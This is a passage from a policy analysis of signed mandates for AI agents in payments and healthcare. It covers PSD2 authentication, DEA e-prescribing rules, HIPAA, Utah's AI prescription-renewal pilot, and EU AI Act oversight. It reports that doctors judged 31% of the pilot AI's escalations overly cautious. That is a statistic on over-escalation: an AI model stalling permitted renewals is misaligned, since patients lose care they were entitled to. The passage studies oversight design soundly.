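Regulators could adapt most of these rules without creating a new area of law. The proposals in the table are inferences from existing or agreed rules, and no regulator has adopted the full set for agents.

| Possible requirement | Rule it would extend | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Let one strong authentication cover an open mandate that has named payees, a ceiling, a total and an end date | Article 85a of the new EU text; registration of Indian e-mandates | The payer never sees the final amount and payee together |
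| Have the payer's bank enforce the total | Spending limits in Article 51 | A bank cannot count payments made through other providers |
| Give notice and time to cancel before unusually large payments | India's 24-hour notice; Regulation E's notice for amounts outside a range | It is too slow for some purchases and adds prompts |
| Treat payments after revocation as unauthorised | Article 49; the notice that ends Regulation E's exception | Banks and merchants would need faster revocation systems |
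| Make the provider produce the signed mandate in a dispute | The burden of proof in Article 55 | Storage is costly, and the records contain personal data |
| Refund purchases that the buyer could not reasonably have expected | Refunds for open amounts in Article 62 | Banks or merchants would pay for other companies' agents |

The most important change would be to dynamic linking. At present the authentication code depends on one payment:

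code = f(amount, payee)

A regulator could allow a code that depends on the whole mandate *M*:

code = f(H(*M*))

The bank would accept a payment under this code only if the payment met the mandate's limits on payee, amount and total. Changing any limit would change the hash and invalidate the code, much as changing the amount invalidates a code today.

Consumer groups could reasonably object that this weakens a successful protection. The EU's evaluation of PSD2 credits strong authentication with reducing fraud, and such authentication is valuable partly because the payer sees the real amount and payee. Studies of approval prompts also suggest that many people would sign limits that are too broad. A regulator could start with a low ceiling, as India did, and raise it when evidence on losses supports an increase. It could also require the trusted surface to show the worst-case total, so that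 the café owner would see the €900 total as well as the €300 per order.

Banks would object to the cost of reading new formats, keeping a running total for each mandate and checking revocations at the moment of payment. Building on the spending limits in Article 51 would reduce that work, because banks will have to count payments against customers' limits anyway. Requiring banks to check every item in a shopping basket would be much harder to justify, since the merchant has that information and the bank usually doesn't.

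Requiring signed mandates as evidence could also harm the customers it is meant to protect, because a bank might treat any valid signature as proof that the customer accepted the result. Under the EU's new text, authentication alone is not necessarily enough, and the bank must invite the customer to explain what happened before it decides against her. A regulator could extend this safeguard to payments made by agents, where the explanation should include the customer's original instruction.

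The evidence would also have to be usable outside one card network. Birch points out that registering an agent with Visa or Mastercard does not provide portable, legally recognised proof of whom the agent represents and what that person authorised. He suggests building on eIDAS, the EU regulation that sets common legal rules for electronic signatures, seals and timestamps. Mandates based on eIDAS would let a merchant in one member state rely on a signature from another member state, but small shops would need software to check it.

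Someone still has to pay when an agent makes a mistake within its limits. Britain's scheme for refunding people tricked into sending bank transfers splits the cost equally between the sending and receiving providers, up to £85,000 with some exceptions. The law firm Freshfields (2026) warns that a similar rule for agents could expose payment providers to large cumulative losses, because agents can authorise payments so quickly. It suggests that providers share the risk with agent developers by contract.

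An equal split between two banks would also leave out the company whose agent made the mistake. In the grinder case, each bank would pay $90, although neither chose the product. Making the agent's provider contribute would give it a reason to improve its software and draft narrower mandates, but might also raise prices or keep small developers out of the market. Refunding every disappointing purchase would encourage users to be careless, so a regulator could limit refunds to cases where the mandate differed from the user's recorded instruction or the agent was compromised.

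## What healthcare regulators require and might require

As of November 2026, no hospital, clinic or pharmacy has publicly reported using a mandate chain. Mandato is still being built and isn't specific to healthcare, and Utah's AI prescribing pilots run under contracts with the state. But healthcare law already divides authority in similar ways. For example, a nurse may prepare a prescription that only a doctor may sign, and a hospital may approve a treatment before it knows who the patients will be.

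### Preparing a prescription and signing it

The strictest American rules cover controlled substances, drugs such as oxycodone and diazepam that federal law restricts because people can misuse them. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) regulates electronic prescriptions for these drugs in Part 1311 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Before a doctor can sign one, she must prove her identity to a federally approved organisation, which gives her a two-factor login credential. Hospitals may check the identities of their own doctors. Each prescription then goes through these steps:

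1. The doctor or a member of her staff enters the details. The rule in CustomsMobile's *Requirements for creating a controlled substance prescription*, a reprint, calls the staff member an "agent" and lets only the doctor sign.
2. The software shows the doctor the date, the patient's name, the drug, the dosage and other details, as the eCFR, the government's online edition of the rules, specifies.
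3. She marks the prescriptions she wants to sign. Under eCFR's *Requirements for signing a controlled substance prescription*, they must all be for one patient.
4. With the details still on the screen, she authenticates with two of three things: a password, a fingerprint or other biometric, and a separate device.
5. The software digitally signs the prescription, archives it and sends it to the pharmacy. It may not send a prescription that nobody has signed this way, according to CustomsMobile.

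The result is close to a closed mandate that the principal signs on a trusted surface. The rule in step 3 also stops a doctor from approving fifty patients' prescriptions with one fingerprint.

The DEA allows two ways of signing a prescription, which resemble AP2's two trust models. Normally the software signs with its own key after the doctor authenticates, much as an agent provider does in AP2. Under eCFR's *Digitally signing the prescription with the individual practitioner's private key*, a doctor with her own digital certificate may sign with her own key instead.

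Unlike AP2, the DEA requires an outside inspection of the software. Under the rule as reprinted by the Pennsylvania Department of Health, the doctor must find out, before using the software for controlled drugs, whether an independent auditor or certifier has confirmed that it handles prescriptions accurately. According to the DEA's *Electronic Prescriptions for Controlled Substances (EPCS) Q&A* (2023), the software company must give her a copy of the auditor's report.

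Giving a doctor the right to sign prescriptions takes two people. eCFR's *Requirements for establishing logical access control* requires each practice to appoint at least two people to manage access, one of them a prescriber with a two-factor credential. One person enters the change and the prescriber approves it, so an attacker who takes over an office manager's account can't use it alone to create a new signer. A doctor who loses her device must report it within one business day of noticing.

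The software must also log when anyone creates, changes, signs, sends or deletes a prescription, or changes access rights. It must check the log every day for security incidents, and its clock must stay within five minutes of official US time.

Under these rules an AI agent could do at most the first step. The doctor would still be responsible for the result, because her duties under the eCFR are the same whoever entered the data. Refills are the closest thing to an open mandate for controlled drugs. For less restricted drugs (Schedules III and IV), a doctor may authorise up to five refills within six months, so the law sets a maximum quota and validity period. The law allows no refills for the most restricted drugs that doctors can prescribe (Schedule II).

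### Standing orders

A standing order is medicine's usual form of advance permission. A doctor signs written instructions that let nurses or pharmacists treat any patient who meets certain criteria, without a new order each time. A standing order for flu vaccination, a common example, specifies who should receive the vaccine, which product and dose to use, which conditions rule it out, and what to do if the patient has a reaction. It often has an end date.

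Under 42 CFR 482.24, American hospitals that treat Medicare patients may use standing orders only if they meet four conditions. The hospital's medical staff and its nursing and pharmacy leaders must approve the order in advance, the order must follow recognised clinical guidelines, and the hospital must review it regularly. After each use, a practitioner responsible for the patient must promptly date, time and authenticate the order in the patient's record.

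Like an open mandate, a standing order has criteria, limits and an expiry, but the people who use it are licensed professionals with duties of their own. A nurse who notices that a patient seems confused can stop and call a doctor, even if the order doesn't mention confusion. Copying a standing order into a mandate word for word would therefore leave out the nurse's judgement.

### A HIPAA authorisation beside a mandate

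Under HIPAA, the main US law on health privacy, a patient signs an authorisation when a doctor, hospital or insurer wants to use her information in a way the law doesn't otherwise permit, such as sending her records to a life insurer. The rule, 45 CFR 164.508, lists what the authorisation must contain, and most items correspond to a field in a mandate.

| HIPAA authorisation | Field in a mandate | Main difference |
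|---|---|---|
| Specific description of the information | Tool and constraints | A program has to be able to test the mandate's version |
| Who may release the information | Verifier | HIPAA allows a class, such as "my doctors" |
| Who may receive it | Agent, or a constraint on the recipient | HIPAA allows a class here too |
| Purpose | Purpose, among the conditions | "At the request of the individual" is enough if the patient starts the request |
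| Expiry date or event | Validity period | An event such as "when my claim is settled" needs a signal that software can read |
| Signature and date | Principal's signature | HIPAA doesn't require a cryptographic signature |
| Notice of the right to revoke in writing | Revocation | Revoking doesn't undo what someone has already done in reliance on the authorisation |

An authorisation with a missing item is invalid, which is similar to refusal by default. The revocation rule favours the organisation that holds the records, because revocation makes an authorisation defective only once that organisation knows about it. A hospital that releases a file before the patient's revocation letter arrives is therefore usually protected, and the patient can't get the information back.

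HIPAA lets doctors use records for treatment without a patient's authorisation, so a clinic's own agent could read a patient's file to prepare a prescription renewal. But the clinic would have to limit what the agent sees. HIPAA's "minimum necessary" rule requires clinics to identify which staff need which kinds of information and make reasonable efforts to limit their access accordingly. An agent that renews blood-pressure tablets might need the patient's medicines, allergies and kidney tests, but not notes from her therapist.

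The rule has two large exceptions: a provider's requests for information for treatment, and releases under a patient's authorisation. If a patient signs an authorisation for "all my records", HIPAA doesn't require anyone to narrow it, so the form or mandate has to be narrow from the start.

HIPAA's security rule (45 CFR 164.312) requires software to record activity in systems that hold electronic health information, and requires a unique identifier for each user. Giving an agent its own identifier would let an auditor distinguish its access from the doctor's. The rule doesn't specify which events to log or require tamper-evident logs, so a signed mandate with receipts would exceed HIPAA's requirements.

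### How Utah's pilot renews a prescription

Utah has gone further than existing prescribing rules allow. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can temporarily waive state requirements to let companies test AI products. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, for a pilot in which AI renews prescriptions. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets a 12-month term that can be extended once, by up to 12 months.

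The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic's software compares the photograph with records from Surescripts, a network that carries electronic prescriptions. The AI then asks whether the drug still works and has caused side effects. It also checks her other medicines, her allergies and whether she has had the right laboratory tests. It renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug or change a dose. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from AI and can refer it to a doctor.

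The list of eligible drugs has 191 entries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. It includes treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, as well as contraceptives and blood thinners. Doctronic left out all injectable drugs, and the agreement excludes controlled substances.

Some press reports made the list sound safer than it is. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) reported that the pilot excluded pain drugs, but the agreement lists ibuprofen and celecoxib. Medical Economics (2026) reported that it excluded drugs that need regular laboratory monitoring, but the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust using blood tests.

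The agreement reduces human review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, plus escalated cases every quarter |

Becker's, citing Politico, describes the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of drugs. That differs from a threshold of 250 patients in total, which the AI could reach after seeing only a handful who take blood thinners. Fierce Healthcare also describes a weaker second phase, in which a doctor checks 10% of cases.

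Sampling in the third phase can detect a general decline in quality, but it would miss many rare errors and so can't protect every patient. Suppose the AI wrongly renews 10 prescriptions out of 1,000 in a month. A random 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and a 10% sample has about a 65% chance.

Every renewal still carries the name of a licensed prescriber. The state has agreed not to discipline the prescriber for relying on the AI, as long as she serves only as the named prescriber and doesn't deal directly with the patient or another healthcare provider. In the third phase, her name could therefore appear on a prescription she has never seen.

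The doctor who first prescribed the drug doesn't sign anything authorizing Doctronic's AI to renew it. The state's waiver gives the AI its authority, while a contract and Doctronic's software set its limits. Doctronic must log every decision, but an auditor couldn't follow signatures from a renewal back to a doctor who had set limits for that patient.

### Results so far

The pilot became public in January 2026. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. When doctors disagreed with the AI, Doctronic rated the risk as minor-to-moderate at most. An outside security test found possible weaknesses when users tried to trick the system, although hard limits blocked controlled substances. The state said it didn't yet have robust evidence of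 benefits.

Utah published results for the first five months in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, that would mean:

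- 655 renewals that the first doctor accepted
- 65 renewals for which the first doctor wanted more information
- 193 escalations that the doctor considered appropriate
- 87 escalations that the doctor considered unnecessary

A second doctor reviewed the cases in which the first wanted more information. The agreement rate rises to 97% if a renewal counts as appropriate whenever either doctor accepted it. This measure is generous because it resolves every disagreement between the doctors in the AI's favour. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent review.

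The pilot is too small to rule out rare harm. Even if none of the 250 patients in the first phase had a serious incident, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Completing the second phase without a serious incident would lower that upper limit to about 0.24%.

The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported in November that the state had kept the programme but removed two drugs from the list.

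### The dispute over the pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The signers objected that the state hadn't consulted them, and warned that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave the example of a patient who comes in for a renewal and mentions a headache or a rash, which means a clinician has to decide whether the drug caused it.

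The state refused to suspend the pilot. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was approving every renewal, that medical specialists had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time. This is a good answer for the first phase but barely addresses the third. Officials have since set up a joint working group with the board.

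Defenders also point to the harm of missed treatment. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county, according to Doctronic's proposal. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle says that when people don't take their medicine, difficulty getting the prescription is the cause in about 30% of cases. The pilot's early data don't show whether AI renewals reduce that figure.

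Liability is unresolved too. According to Becker's, Doctronic's malpractice insurance holds the AI to the same standard as a doctor. The agreement also preserves injured patients' right to sue. But Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't decided whether the company bears the responsibility that a signing doctor normally has.

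A state waiver also can't remove federal requirements. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software that affects treatment. It told Politico that the pilot was outside its remit, according to Becker's. AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that some experts disagree, and that Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had sought FDA permission.

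Utah has meanwhile approved more pilots. One lets August AI renew long-term medicines for stable adults. If a patient hasn't had the required monitoring, the system must return the case to a clinician, according to Hindustan Times' *Utah tests AI prescribing, should India pay attention?*. Another, run by Nolla Health, lets AI write first prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. Nolla met with the licensing board before approval, and a doctor the board chose will oversee the reviews.

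### Denials that California keeps from software

California restricts software in the opposite situation, when it might withhold care. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI when deciding whether a treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care on the basis of medical necessity. A licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must make that decision and consider the patient's history and circumstances.

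The law doesn't stop software from approving care. In Mandato's terms, an insurer could set approvals to "auto" and forbid the agent to issue denials on medical grounds. If a request for a knee scan fails one of the agent's constraints, the verifier should stop the agent from approving it, but must not treat this refusal by default as a denial of the scan. The request has to go to a clinician soon enough that the wait doesn't delay care. California normally gives insurers up to five business days to decide, or 72 hours in urgent cases.

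A clinician could still sign the software's proposed denials without reading them. Records of how long each review took, like the times in Schrock's receipts, would help a regulator detect this.

### Logs and human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets broader duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 12 requires such a system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. The system's supplier and the organisation using it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. That minimum could be too short for a year-long mandate, since a patient might dispute a January renewal in September.

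Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The article doesn't require a person to approve every action.

The duties reach medical and financial systems by two routes:

| Route | Examples | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III | Credit scoring of individuals; pricing of life and health insurance; triage of emergency patients; decisions on eligibility for public healthcare | 2 December 2027 |
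| AI in regulated products that need an outside assessment | Many medical devices, including most software that guides treatment | 2 August 2028 |

Both dates come from the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that postponed the original deadlines. An agent that decides whether to renew a prescription would probably count as medical device software, so the later date would apply. The café owner's ordering agent doesn't fit either route. The Act excludes software that detects financial fraud from its credit-scoring category.

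Racioppi argues that Mandato would help companies meet both articles. Its tamper-evident log addresses Article 12, although the article doesn't require logs to be tamper-evident. For Article 14, each signed oversight class records who decided that an action could run without supervision. This falls short of what Article 14 requires, because a doctor's signature on "auto" shows who made the choice, but not that anyone understood the system or was available to stop it. Racioppi describes the mapping as indicative and not as legal advice.

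### A renewal mandate

Suppose a doctor in the United States treats a patient's high blood pressure with lisinopril, which can raise potassium and affect the kidneys. She prescribes 90 tablets and signs a mandate that lets the clinic's agent release three more supplies during the year. The clinic's prescribing system is the verifier. The numbers below illustrate the format and aren't clinical advice.

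| Field | Example | What existing US law dictates |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The patient's doctor | State law requires a licensed prescriber |
| Agent | The clinic's renewal agent, with its own key | HIPAA requires a unique user identifier, but not a key |
| Patient | One named person | A prescription must identify the patient |
| Drug list | Lisinopril 20 mg tablets only | A prescription must state the drug and strength |
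| Dose | One tablet a day, unchanged | A prescription must include directions |
| Quantity and refills | 90 tablets, up to three times, at least 80 days apart | The quantity and number of refills, but not usually the interval |
| Laboratory values | Potassium 3.5 to 5.0 mmol/L; creatinine at most 115 µmol/L; results no more than 365 days old | No fixed values; the doctor must meet the professional standard of care |
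| Expiry | 12 months after signing | State law limits how long a prescription lasts, often to one year |
| Escalation | To the doctor within two working days if any check fails | No general rule; Utah's agreement requires escalation in its pilot |
| Record | A signed receipt for each decision | HIPAA requires activity logs, but not signed receipts |

The prescribing system lets the agent release a supply only if every check passes. Suppose the patient asks for more tablets on day 80, with a potassium result of 4.6 and a creatinine result of 88 from five months ago. Both are within range, so the system releases 90 tablets. If her potassium were 5.4, or the clinic had no recent result, the request would go to her doctor.

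Refusal by default needs to be modified here, because stopping a medicine can also cause harm. The patient still has ten tablets left when she makes her request, which gives the doctor time to respond. If nobody answers within two working days, the system should alert a second doctor. Many states also let pharmacists supply a few days' medicine in an emergency.

The laboratory results must come from a source that the agent can't alter, such as a signed record from the laboratory. In Utah's pilot, Doctronic's AI gathers the medical history by questioning the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the state should require the pilot to have access to the patient's electronic health record. This mandate would require such access, because nobody can enforce a potassium limit without a reliable potassium result.

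Unit errors are as dangerous here as in payments. Some laboratories report creatinine in micromoles per litre and others in milligrams per decilitre. A result of 4.0 mg/dL indicates severe kidney damage, but a program that compared only the number 4.0 with a limit of 115 µmol/L would accept it. The mandate should specify the unit as well as the number. Mandato's constraints can't do calculations, so the prescribing system would have to supply the age of each result in days.

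The agent can release at most 270 tablets of one drug at one dose, and the 80-day interval stops it from releasing them all at once. As with a budget, a single system has to keep the count.

A doctor can already write "three refills" on a prescription, and the pharmacy will supply them without checking the patient's potassium. The mandate narrows that permission by adding conditions. Because the doctor has authorised the whole supply herself, this design may not need a waiver like Utah's, although lawyers would have to check each state's rules. The FDA might still treat the software as a medical device.

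### The judgement that stays with the doctor

The mandate could require the patient to answer fixed questions, such as whether she is pregnant or has a new cough. A "yes" would send the request to her doctor, because lisinopril can harm a fetus and often causes a dry cough. The program can check whether the answer is "yes", but it can't determine whether the cough comes from the drug or a cold. It also can't detect that a patient who answers "no" sounds breathless or has been skipping tablets because they make her dizzy.

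The doctor also has to choose the limits. A creatinine ceiling of 115 might be sensible for one patient but too high for a small, elderly woman whose kidneys are failing at a lower reading. Perhaps most importantly, the doctor has to decide whether the patient should still be taking the drug at all, which can't be determined from normal laboratory results. The 12-month expiry enforces an annual appointment at which the doctor can consider this.

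### Rules that regulators could add

Regulators could borrow safeguards from the rules for controlled substances. They could require two people to approve any change to an AI system's drug list or laboratory limits, as the DEA does for changes to access rights. Doctronic, for example, already hopes to add more medicines to its list, including drugs for diabetes. Regulators could also require an independent audit of the software before doctors rely on it.

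Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes its AI after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Mandates that name the model version, as Mandato's do, would keep an upgraded model from working under the old approval, and a regulator could require the new version to repeat the first review phase. But small fixes would also trigger new reviews, so a regulator would have to decide which changes need one.

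Reviews should cover each class of drugs separately, because good results with allergy tablets are little evidence of how the AI will perform with blood thinners. With 250 reviewed patients in each of ten classes, doctors would have to check 2,500 patients before the AI worked alone. That would cost more and take longer, but the added cost and delay would fall mainly on the company that wants to reduce human review.

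The prescription record should also show whether a person reviewed the renewal. The law firm Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* raises the question of how a pharmacist's own duty to check a prescription applies when AI makes the decision. Utah's label shows the pharmacist that AI was involved, but a doctor's name beside it could wrongly suggest that the doctor reviewed the renewal. A signed mandate and receipt could separately identify the doctor who set the limits, the software that applied them, and anyone who checked the result.

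Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania would go further and license clinical AI, requiring each system to meet common standards before it practises. Licensing would test whether the AI is competent, which no mandate can do. But it wouldn't set limits for a particular patient, so a licensed system would still need something like the lisinopril mandate.
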